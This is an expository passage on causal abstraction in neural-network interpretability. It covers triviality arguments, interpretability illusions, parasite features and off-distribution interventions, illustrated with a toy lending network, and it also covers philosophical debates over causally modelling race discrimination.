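Philosophers met a version of this problem decades earlier. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if one can map its states to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. But a rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of physical states. If any mapping is allowed, one can pair these states in order with the computation's states, and the rock then counts as carrying out the computation. Putnam himself in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, used such "triviality arguments" against simple accounts of computation.

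David Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper on whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton. He required the system to have a separate part for each component of the computation, with matching causal relations between the parts. The rock fails this requirement because changing one part of it would not have the effects that the computation requires.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that Sutter and colleagues have in effect found a stronger triviality argument. The maps in that argument give each variable its own coordinate, and every swap has the predicted effect, so requiring causal structure to match doesn't exclude them.

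Geiger and colleagues are inclined to keep the definition and accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is very contrived, because the map does let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think a claim of this kind can be true without explaining much. Beyond explaining a fixed list of behaviours, people usually want to know what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training, and a contrived map doesn't help them predict either.

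Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, both "same" or both "different". If the child has learned a general method, it should also work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation is useful if it makes predictions like this about new cases. Huang, Tao and colleagues found that linear subspaces helped to predict a language model's mistakes when the currency changed. Geiger and colleagues cite this study as evidence that well-chosen variables can support such predictions.

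They also take reassurance from how hard the contrived maps were to find, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) couldn't learn them. RevNets did fail to learn a map for the algorithm that stores the first object, but they learned maps for the other algorithms, including ones the network had not been trained to use.

Their position is consistent, but their sense of "implements" is too weak for an audit. In that sense, the toy lending network implements the model that compares M with the applicant's group, even though changing the group never changes the decision. An auditor who reports that a network implements a discriminatory rule would also have to state which maps the search allowed and whether the match held for new kinds of applicant.

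### Is there a reason to allow only linear maps?

The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. It is somewhat plausible, since the weighted sums at the start of each layer can easily pick out a direction. Researchers have used linear methods successfully for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and much else. But most of these studies looked only for linear structure, so they can't show how much nonlinear structure they missed.

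There are clear exceptions in small networks. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. Some networks used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no linear subspace contains one without the other. The researchers called these "onion" representations.

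Some apparent exceptions to linear representation turned out to be less clear. A model trained on the board game Othello seemed to represent the board non-linearly, until other researchers found a linear representation by asking whether a piece belonged to the current player instead of whether it was black or white. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, which DAS can swap using two directions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

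So a linear map is a reasonable default for language models, with a fair amount of evidence behind it. The experiments with And-Or and And-Or-And also favor restricting the map, because only the more restricted maps identified the algorithm that the network had learned. But linearity is still an assumption about the network. If a lender's network stored group in an onion-like form, it could use group in every decision and a linear search might still find nothing. A high linear IIA is therefore more informative than a low one, although linear maps can also produce false positives.

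### Several explanations for one small network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used whole neurons instead of learned maps, and trained networks small enough for the researchers to check a huge number of possible explanations.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation must include which simpler logical operations the network combines and where it carries them out. The team searched for explanations in two ways.

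They started from two candidate algorithms and tried every assignment of each algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons. Both algorithms achieved an IIA of 100%, with a combined total of 159 different successful assignments, not counting redundant ones.

They deleted neurons and connections from the network in every possible combination and found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that still computed XOR without errors. They then looked for logical operations whose values matched the activations of each remaining neuron. This gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

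The larger number is less relevant to causal abstraction, because these interpretations had to fit the activations but did not have to pass swap tests. Many of the 159 assignments also contradict each other less than they seem to. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may well compute a value in one layer and pass a copy to the next. The finding that two different algorithms passed is harder to dismiss.

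Still, swapping whole neurons ruled out most algorithms. In another XOR network of the same size, the team tested all 56 formulas for XOR that the network had enough layers to compute, and only four had a perfect alignment.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful assignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations. A somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Researchers don't know whether large language models have the same problem, because they can't enumerate the explanations for models that large.

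Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both without needing to choose between them. If the aim is to predict or control a network, several good explanations may be as useful as one. The choice matters more when people disagree about the explanation itself. If one explanation of a lending network refers to group and another doesn't, and both pass every swap, we can't tell from the score whether the lender's system relies on group.

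Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because in these experiments simplicity never narrowed the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. The Causal Abstraction Error later accounted for these parts.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to the same result by asking an easier question, whether two networks work in the same way, without identifying how either one works. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two networks share an explanation, one network's activations should resemble the other network's at least as closely as they resemble those of its own variants.

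They tested this on 600 transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each transformer used one of six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that look for duplicates. The method also separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models on indirect object identification, in line with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

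This could let an auditor study a small model and apply the findings to a larger one. But Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so their method also depends on linear structure. For the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they relied on circuits from earlier studies to decide which components could safely change, and a network may have many valid circuits.

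## Can a variable pass the test without being used?

Like contrived non-linear maps, a swap along a single straight direction, the kind DAS normally makes, can falsely suggest that a network uses a variable. This can happen if one direction in a layer separates the inputs by that variable and another, unrelated direction affects the output. A swap along a direction halfway between the two changes the output by an amount that depends on the variable, even though the network itself never connects the variable to the output.

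### How the toy lending network can seem to use group

In the toy lending network, h3 holds the applicant's group and has an outgoing weight of zero, while h1 = a − b affects the decision. Suppose an auditor swaps activations along the direction (h1 + h3)/√2. The base applicant has no income, no debt, postcode 0 and group −1, so the network rejects the application. The source applicant differs only in being in group +1.

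1. Along this direction, the base is at −1/√2 and the source is at 1/√2, a difference of √2.
2. Moving the base by √2 along the direction adds 1 to h1 and 1 to h3.
3. Now h1 is 1, h2 is still 0 and their sum is 1, so the network approves.

Without intervention, the network rejects both applicants, and changing group (g) in the input never changes a decision. But a swap between these applicants, who differ only in group, turns a rejection into an approval. A careless auditor would wrongly report group as a cause.

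A slightly more flexible map can make the false match perfect. In the segregated population, group +1 lives in postcode 1 and group −1 lives in postcode 0. The auditor proposes that the network computes a variable G, which is 1 for group +1 and 0 for group −1, and that it approves an applicant when a − b + G is at least 1. This rule gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant because G always equals the postcode.

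Swaps along (h1 + h3)/√2 agree with this model on all 24 pairs in which both applicants have the same a − b. Over all 64 pairs they agree on only 52, compared with 48 if the network is left alone. The 12 failures occur because the swap also moves h1 halfway towards the source's a − b. A rotation can't avoid this, since it uses the same direction to measure the difference between two applicants and to change the activations.

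An invertible linear map that isn't a rotation can measure along one direction and make the change along another. Let the new coordinates be u = h3, v = h1 − ½h3 and w = h2, and swap only u. Since h1 = v + ½u, h1 rises by 1 if the swap replaces group −1 with group +1, falls by 1 in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. The network and the false model now agree on all 64 swaps. They also agree on all 64 if the auditor copies h2, the neuron the network really uses.

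### The interpretability illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a version of this problem and calls it an interpretability illusion. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output. The neurons hold x, 0 and x, and their outgoing weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron is disconnected, so it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

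Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Copying the third neuron changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons adds 2 to each, so the hidden layer holds 3, 2 and 1, and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap creates a second route for x that the network doesn't otherwise use.

The team then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. As in the Pythia experiments, the task was indirect object identification, in which the model should end a sentence with the name that has occurred only once. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing, but DAS found a direction in it that appeared to carry the position.

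The block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions and repeated the swap. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. There they kept only the part that the heads known to choose the name can pick up. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where anything over 100% means that the preference reversed:

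| What the swap copies | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components respond to | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. In the feed-forward block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and copying everything makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The team also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original, which can't be evidence of something the block learned in training.

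They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swaps along learned directions could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect vanished in the same two checks. This may also explain why researchers can overwrite a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it, since the edit can also work through a dormant pathway.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

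Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that inputs make activations vary in many directions, which need not line up with the directions that affect later layers. A faithful direction may therefore have a component that doesn't affect later layers, and removing that component can weaken a good explanation.

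Their example is the third neuron in the small copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Later computation responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), and the third neuron's direction has a component of (0, 0.4, 0.2) along that line. Swapping only this component changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. By that standard, the third neuron's direction counts as an illusion even though it is faithful.

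The 20% depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives 5 again. But swapping along the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling that direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one. Because this network has a single output, only one direction matters to later computation, so the check can't separate the two cases. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. They argue that it isn't artificial in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

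Wu and colleagues also thought the experimental evidence was weak. The swap in the feed-forward block changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. Their own study of Alpaca had reached an IIA of about 85%. The preference measure can also show a large effect when no answer changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, that counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes half of the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

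In the experiment on facts, DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair, so it could have learned simply to return the source's answer. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't affect the experiment on names, where the test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

The two teams' measurements largely agree. Wu and colleagues also found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block, and Geiger later co-authored the conference version of the original paper. The remaining dispute is about what a successful swap shows. It shows that someone can control the output through the chosen direction, but an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's network relies on group needs evidence of what happens when nobody intervenes.

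### Activations that no input produces

After the rotated swap in the toy lending network, h3 is 0, although every applicant's group is −1 or +1. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied such departures from a network's natural activations and found them with several common methods, including Boundless DAS. These departures are hard to avoid. If the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, combining one coordinate from a point on its edge with the other coordinate from another edge point can produce a point √2 × r from the centre.

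A departure is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a pathway that is inactive for ordinary inputs. In one of the team's examples, a small network assigns inputs to class A or class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input from class B changes the answer to A, as a researcher would expect. But for one kind of input, the change comes entirely from a neuron that is inactive for every natural input of either class. A departure can also have no visible effect in the researcher's tests but change the answer in another context.

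Grant and colleagues stress that the harm done by unnatural activations depends on the claim being tested. In the toy lending network, setting h3 to 0 does not undermine a claim about how h1 and h2 determine the decision, since nothing later in the network uses h3. The claim that group matters is still false. With the more flexible map, the same swap produces h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and h3 = 1, the same activations as an applicant with income, no debt, postcode 0 and group +1. If the data include such applicants, no measure of distance from natural activations can detect the problem.

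To keep swaps closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search. It compares the swapped activations with the average for real inputs that have the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced departures from natural activations without lowering IIA. They caution that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a geometric reason. A learned swap never changes the activations by more than the full difference between the base and the source, so it can activate a hidden pathway while staying within the normal scale.

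Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations is a useful warning sign. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to seven billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. The researchers switched the pathways off after a successful swap to see whether its success had depended on them.

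On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, so using distance from natural activations to tell them apart was worse than guessing. When DAS trained on models with the three more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task relied mainly on those pathways. The share was lower when the model already had a strong signal of its own, and it was at most 7% when GPT-2 chose between "is" and "are".

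The later layers gave a better warning sign. Liu and Chen reran each successful swap while keeping every later neuron they examined within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer collapsed, the swap had probably used an unnatural pathway. This check worked well for the three more visible kinds of pathway but often failed for a fourth, in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural.

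In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps failed this check. But when the researchers barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its few successes on "is" and "are" failed the check. These figures don't show how common hidden pathways are, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range.

### Parasite features

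In Makelov and colleagues' example, the neuron that changes the output is inactive in normal operation, whereas in the toy lending network it is h1, which affects ordinary decisions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies this broader problem. The team includes all four researchers who proved that non-linear maps can align any network with any algorithm, and the new paper shows that linear maps can also produce false matches.

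They define two kinds of direction:

- A **discriminative direction** separates inputs by a feature. Activations for inputs with the feature lie above some value δ along it, and all others lie below −δ.
- A **steering direction** controls an output. Whenever an activation lies above some value t along it, the network gives one output, and below −t it gives the other.

A feature found with an alignment map is a parasite feature if it combines a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues don't fully formalize causal independence, but they suggest it usually holds if the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or if moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output.

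Their theorem for linear maps rests on a simple calculation. The map measures how far apart the source and the base are along the discriminative direction, then moves the base c times as far along the steering direction. Two things have to go right:

- If both inputs have the same feature value, the output must not change. They differ by at most the spread s within a class, so the movement c × s must be smaller than m, the shortest distance from any natural activation to a steering threshold.
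- If the feature values differ, the output must change. The two inputs are more than 2δ apart, so the movement is more than 2δc. This must be enough to take even the most distant activation, at M, past the threshold on the other side.

A suitable c therefore exists whenever

(M + t) / (2δ) < m / s

and the two directions aren't parallel. Inputs that form tight, well-separated clusters make this easy to satisfy, and the directions can be at right angles and concern unrelated things. In the toy lending network, everyone in a group has exactly the same h3, so s is 0 and the right-hand side has no limit.

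For rotations, the conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify the movement. Each class must lie more than M + t from the midpoint along the discriminative direction, and the spread within a class along that direction plus the spread along the steering direction must be less than 2m. Standard DAS is therefore less vulnerable to parasite features, but not immune to them.

Both proofs also take for granted that the algorithm gives the network's own answers when nobody intervenes.

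In the first experiment, the team chose a rule that no competent language model should follow. The subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "The man next to the counter" should lead to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" to "are". They used Pythia-1B, which handles ordinary agreement well. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which is slightly more flexible than standard DAS. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. Using the trained map to swap the subject's gender strongly affected the probabilities of singular and plural verbs. Pythia doesn't follow the false rule on ordinary sentences, so this is evidence that the swaps control its probabilities, not that the rule and the model match exactly in the theorem's sense.

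Plain rotations had a weaker effect in Pythia, but in GPT-2 Medium they did about as well as the more flexible maps. In one early layer, both made the intended kind of verb roughly 12 times as likely relative to the other kind. This may mean that standard DAS also finds parasite features in some models, but the team didn't investigate the cause.

The second experiment is more worrying because the hypothesis is reasonable. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens, and a model might store whether to carry as a variable. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Standard DAS had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers more than 99% of these questions correctly. The slightly more flexible map found a direction in layer 20 that passed the test. From the swaps alone, a researcher would probably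 have concluded that the model has a carry variable and that standard DAS was too simple to find it.

### Which checks expose a false match?

The simplest check is to remove the proposed subspace and see whether the network can still do the task. For the carry variable, Sutter and colleagues removed both dimensions that the linear transformation used, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The drop is slightly larger than for the random pairs, but far too small if the model needs those two dimensions whenever it carries. The model apparently didn't need the subspace to produce its answer, even though intervening on the subspace was enough to change that answer.

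Ablation alone can't show whether a model uses a variable. Other components sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it. Ablation can also cause a large drop by altering something other than the proposed variable. In the toy lending network, setting (h1 + h3)/√2 to zero changes the decision for 4 of the 16 kinds of applicant because this also alters h1, while setting h3 alone to zero changes none. Ablation can't test the rule linking gender to verb number, because Pythia doesn't perform that task.

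Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space that their map had found and recorded how the output changed. In both experiments, the inputs formed two clusters along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. All the natural inputs lay in a region where the output stayed the same. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones, so a single direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

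This picture is strong evidence of a parasite feature, but the right angles don't prove it. The map shows only two dimensions, and a network could connect the directions through activations outside those dimensions. Mechanisms in a model can also offset an interaction between two directions during normal operation, which makes independence hard to define, let alone observe.

Copying the whole layer is another check when the two inputs differ only in the variable of interest. If two applicants to the toy lending network differ only in group, copying all three neurons leaves the rejection in place, which contradicts the result of the swap along (h1 + h3)/√2. If their postcodes also differ, the full copy may change the decision because of the postcode instead. A full copy can also miss a variable that acts through two pathways whose effects cancel out.

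Researchers can also test whether the same map would support an absurd hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues trained it to use the carry information to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Adding 7 for a carry would not help a model compute the sum, so the map's success at changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence of a real carry variable. Still, the method can also find real variables, and the model may represent the carry in some other way.

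Testing on new inputs helps less here than it does with non-linear maps, which failed on unfamiliar names in an untrained model. A parasite feature can generalise because both its directions are real. The carry variable passed on 1,000 held-out sums. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues linked the topic of a review to its verdict, so that replacing food with entertainment changed the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" even when the adjectives stayed the same. With nouns and adjectives that didn't occur in training, the swap still made the intended verdict about 37 times as likely relative to the other. But swaps within a topic, which should have had no effect, also shifted the probabilities.

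New inputs are most informative when the proposed explanation and its rivals predict different outputs for them. For the false model of the segregated population, one such input is an applicant from group −1 with postcode 1, no income and no debt. The model predicts rejection, but the network approves the applicant.

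## What counts as changing a person's race and nothing else?

In the toy lending network, group is a separate input, so an auditor can change it without changing the applicant's postcode. But a real person's race is bound up with their name, their schools and the neighbourhood they grew up in. To test whether race drives a decision about them, an auditor first has to say which of these would change along with race and which would stay the same.

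The usual definition of direct discrimination is causal, which makes this question hard to avoid. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) states that someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes them to be treated worse. On the interventionist view of causes, that means asking how the same person would have been treated if their race were different and everything else were unchanged.

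### Résumés and courts

Audit studies try to run this comparison as an experiment by sending decision-makers applications that differ only in a cue to a protected attribute. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than the others. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, better résumés brought 30% more callbacks for white names and no significant increase for Black names.

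American courts have described discrimination similarly. The test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in a 2019 Phenomenal World essay, was whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court later applied a "but-for" test to the federal law against workplace discrimination, which means to "change one thing at a time" and check whether the result is different. Anything that makes a difference is a but-for cause, and an outcome can have several.

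The justices in *Bostock* disagreed about what it means to change one thing. An employer had fired a gay man, and the question was whether this was discrimination because of sex. *Bostock and Conceptual Causation*, by Krishnamurthi and Salib, sets out the two sides. The majority described the employee as a man attracted to men. If we change his sex and keep the attraction to men, we get a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, so sex was a but-for cause. Justice Alito's dissent kept sexual orientation fixed instead. The employer would also have fired a gay woman, so on this description sex made no difference. Each side changes one thing and assumes the same facts about the employer, but they keep different characteristics fixed.

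### The modularity problem

The variables in a causal model must be modular, meaning that setting one must not already amount to setting another, and these tests may not meet that requirement. One variable may still cause another to change. Painting a ball blue may stop a trained bird from pecking at it, but the painting and the bird's response are two different events. By contrast, changing a ball from red to blue can be the same event as changing it from crimson to cyan, so a model can't treat colour and shade as separate causes.

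Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that race and sex violate this requirement. Mossé and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. A person suffers direct discrimination only if a protected attribute causes them to receive worse treatment.
2. Causal models require modularity.
3. Causal models of discrimination often have to include the things that constitute the attribute. Audit studies change names, for example, and names are part of what race is.
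4. Causal models therefore can't express claims about discrimination, because they would have to contain an attribute alongside its own constituents.

The third step depends on social constructionism, the view that social practices rather than biology make racial categories what they are. On this view, having a name that people hear as Black can be part of being Black in America. If race were a gene, the name could only be a distant effect of it.

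Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to explain the difference between constituting and causing. Believing in the resurrection, attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority constitute being Catholic, whereas a Catholic upbringing causes someone to be Catholic. A causal diagram with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Mass" implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what Catholicism is.

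Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mainly criticize a standard analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. Judea Pearl's causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. Holding the department fixed and changing the applicant's sex isolates the direct effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the pattern of who applies where is part of what sex means in our society. They argue that if people didn't think of mathematics as male, the category of sex would itself be somewhat different.

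To explain why they think this matters, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unfair, but it is an individual quirk. It would become the kind of discrimination the law addresses only if society also sorted people by their earlobes in many other ways, such as steering them towards certain careers. But a causal diagram would show those other ways as separate effects, and holding them fixed would remove what made the officer's treatment discriminatory.

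This is a good argument that a causal test can't explain why discrimination is wrong, but a less convincing one that the test can't detect unequal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can tell an employer that a particular candidate is Catholic but never attends Mass, and see how the employer responds. They doubt that the result isolates an effect of Catholicism in general.

An earlier article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019), goes further and rejects the causal definition of discrimination altogether. Kohler-Hausmann argues that treating race as something an experimenter can apply to otherwise identical people requires reducing it to signs such as skin colour or a name. Kohler-Hausmann regards discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, like cruelty, that both describes and evaluates an action. Identifying discrimination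 therefore requires an account of the practices that make up race and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

### Three ways to change something else

Other researchers keep the causal test but change what it manipulates. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) discusses two earlier proposals of this kind and adds a third.

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that the cause is the decision-maker's perception of race. This fits audit studies well, since a name on a résumé changes what the employer believes about an applicant who doesn't exist. But perceived race can't simply replace race in a larger causal model, because an employer's perception today didn't cause the earlier discrimination that kept someone out of a good school. The modularity problem also returns, because perceiving someone as Black affects how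 people perceive their university or job history. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond to this approach in *What is perceived when race is perceived* (2024). They accept that such tests are possible but argue that interpreting them requires both a theory of race and a moral theory.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks" that includes names, neighbourhoods and skin colour. An experiment can change one stick at a time. Weinberger objects that this doesn't explain why researchers choose the sticks they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find names that were much more common among African Americans, then ran a survey to check that people recognised them as African American names. They left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents didn't perceive them as African American, although the birth records showed that they disproportionately were. If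 a name mattered only as a part of race, this check would have been unnecessary.

Weinberger proposes that the names are signals of race. Let C be the category, S a signal that reliably tracks it, and Y the outcome. The experimenter changes S from the value it would have if C were c to the value it would have if C were c′, leaving C unchanged, and observes Y. Unlike in an ordinary intervention, which would set the name without regard to race, the experimenter deliberately chooses a name that carries information about race.

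One advantage is that the category doesn't have to be reducible to its signals. A painting's authenticity affects its price, and one could test this by telling buyers that a genuine painting is a forgery. The test wouldn't show that authenticity is nothing more than the label, even though social conventions are the reason it is worth so much. Weinberger makes the same point about status using Kohler-Hausmann's own example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and others step off the pavement for them. Giving a commoner a cape wouldn't explain why Royals have their privileges, but it would be a good test of whether people on that pavement treat Royals differently.

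The method works best when the signal is isolated, as it is on a short résumé. In 2017, academics staged a play that repeated the words and gestures of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump from a 2016 presidential debate, with an actor of the opposite gender in each role. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original. This doesn't show that Clinton's gender hadn't hurt the campaign, because audiences react differently to a man who smiles a lot. A better experiment would have to change the smiling too, then perhaps the tone of voice, and it isn't clear where the changes should stop. Weinberger accepts that in such cases it may no longer make sense to ask about the effect of gender alone.

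Mossé and colleagues think the proposal concedes too little to constructionism. The causal model is modular only if everything the experiment changes or holds fixed is a signal of race and not a constituent of it. If names, universities, jobs and neighbourhoods are all signals, hardly anything is left for race to consist of. This objection is stronger against a model of a whole career than against an experiment that changes a single name.

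(Another response, *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), avoids modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals. These leave a model's rules intact and ask what earlier conditions would have had to be different for another outcome to occur.)

### Race as a high-level variable

All of these proposals assume that every relevant variable belongs in one causal model. Mossé and colleagues reject this assumption, putting race in a high-level model and its constituents in a low-level one. Modularity then has to hold only within each model. Changing someone's race still means changing some of its constituents, but this is no more of a problem than having to change the motion of a gas's molecules to change its temperature.

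Two of the four researchers, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard, had helped to develop the theory of causal abstraction, and the definitions are the same ones used for neural networks. Here, though, the low-level variables are features of people, such as names and universities, and the decision-maker may be a human manager. Nobody swaps activations. The alignment comes from a theory of what race is, whereas DAS learns one from a network's behaviour.

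Mossé and colleagues explain the idea with Yablo's bird, which pecks at anything red. The pecking is caused by the exact shade in the low-level model and by the colour in the high-level model. The alignment τ maps crimson and scarlet to "red", and cyan and turquoise to "blue", and leaves pecking unchanged. Changing the target from crimson to cyan in the low-level model stops the pecking, and so does changing it from red to blue in the high-level model. The two models' results also match for every other pair of shades, so the alignment is causally consistent.

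Social categories will rarely fit this well. A later draft, in which Mossé and colleagues use gender as the main example, therefore defines an approximate version. An alignment is ε-consistent if, for every low-level intervention I,

D( τ(P_low after I), P_high after τ(I) ) < ε

Here P_low and P_high are the probabilities of the outcomes in the two models, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a single yes-or-no outcome, D can be the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

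In these terms, an audit study changes a résumé and treats the result as the effect of changing the group:

P(callback | do(group 1)) − P(callback | do(group 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

where "do" marks an intervention. The experiment measures only the right-hand side. The equation holds if the alignment is causally consistent, because then it doesn't matter which of the many possible changes to a résumé the researchers use to change the group.

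### One employer and two verdicts

The same employer can look discriminatory under one alignment and innocent under another. Mossé and colleagues compare changing a name from Greg to Jamal with changing a university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. Suppose an employer calls applicants back at these (invented) rates:

| Name | University | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | Harvard | 12% |
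| Jamal | Harvard | 12% |
| Greg | Howard | 8% |
| Jamal | Howard | 8% |

The first alignment maps only the name to race and treats the university as a separate variable, qualification. Changing race then means changing Greg to Jamal and keeping the university the same. The callback rate doesn't change, so under this alignment race has no effect and the employer doesn't racially discriminate.

The second alignment treats the name and the university as together making up race. Greg from Harvard counts as white, Jamal from Howard counts as Black, and the mixed résumés count as neither. Under this alignment, changing race from white to Black lowers the callback rate from 12% to 8%, so race causes worse treatment.

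Both alignments are exactly consistent, because each high-level model predicts correctly for every intervention that has a translation. The first predicts 12% for Harvard and 8% for Howard, whatever the applicant's race. The second predicts 12% for white applicants and 8% for Black ones. More data on this employer couldn't settle which verdict is right, because both sides already accept every number in the table. They disagree about whether attending Howard is part of being Black.

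The same issue arises in the toy lending network, where flipping g never changes a decision. But if living in postcode 1 is part of what belonging to group +1 means, then changing an applicant's group also changes their postcode, which changes the decision for half of all applicants.

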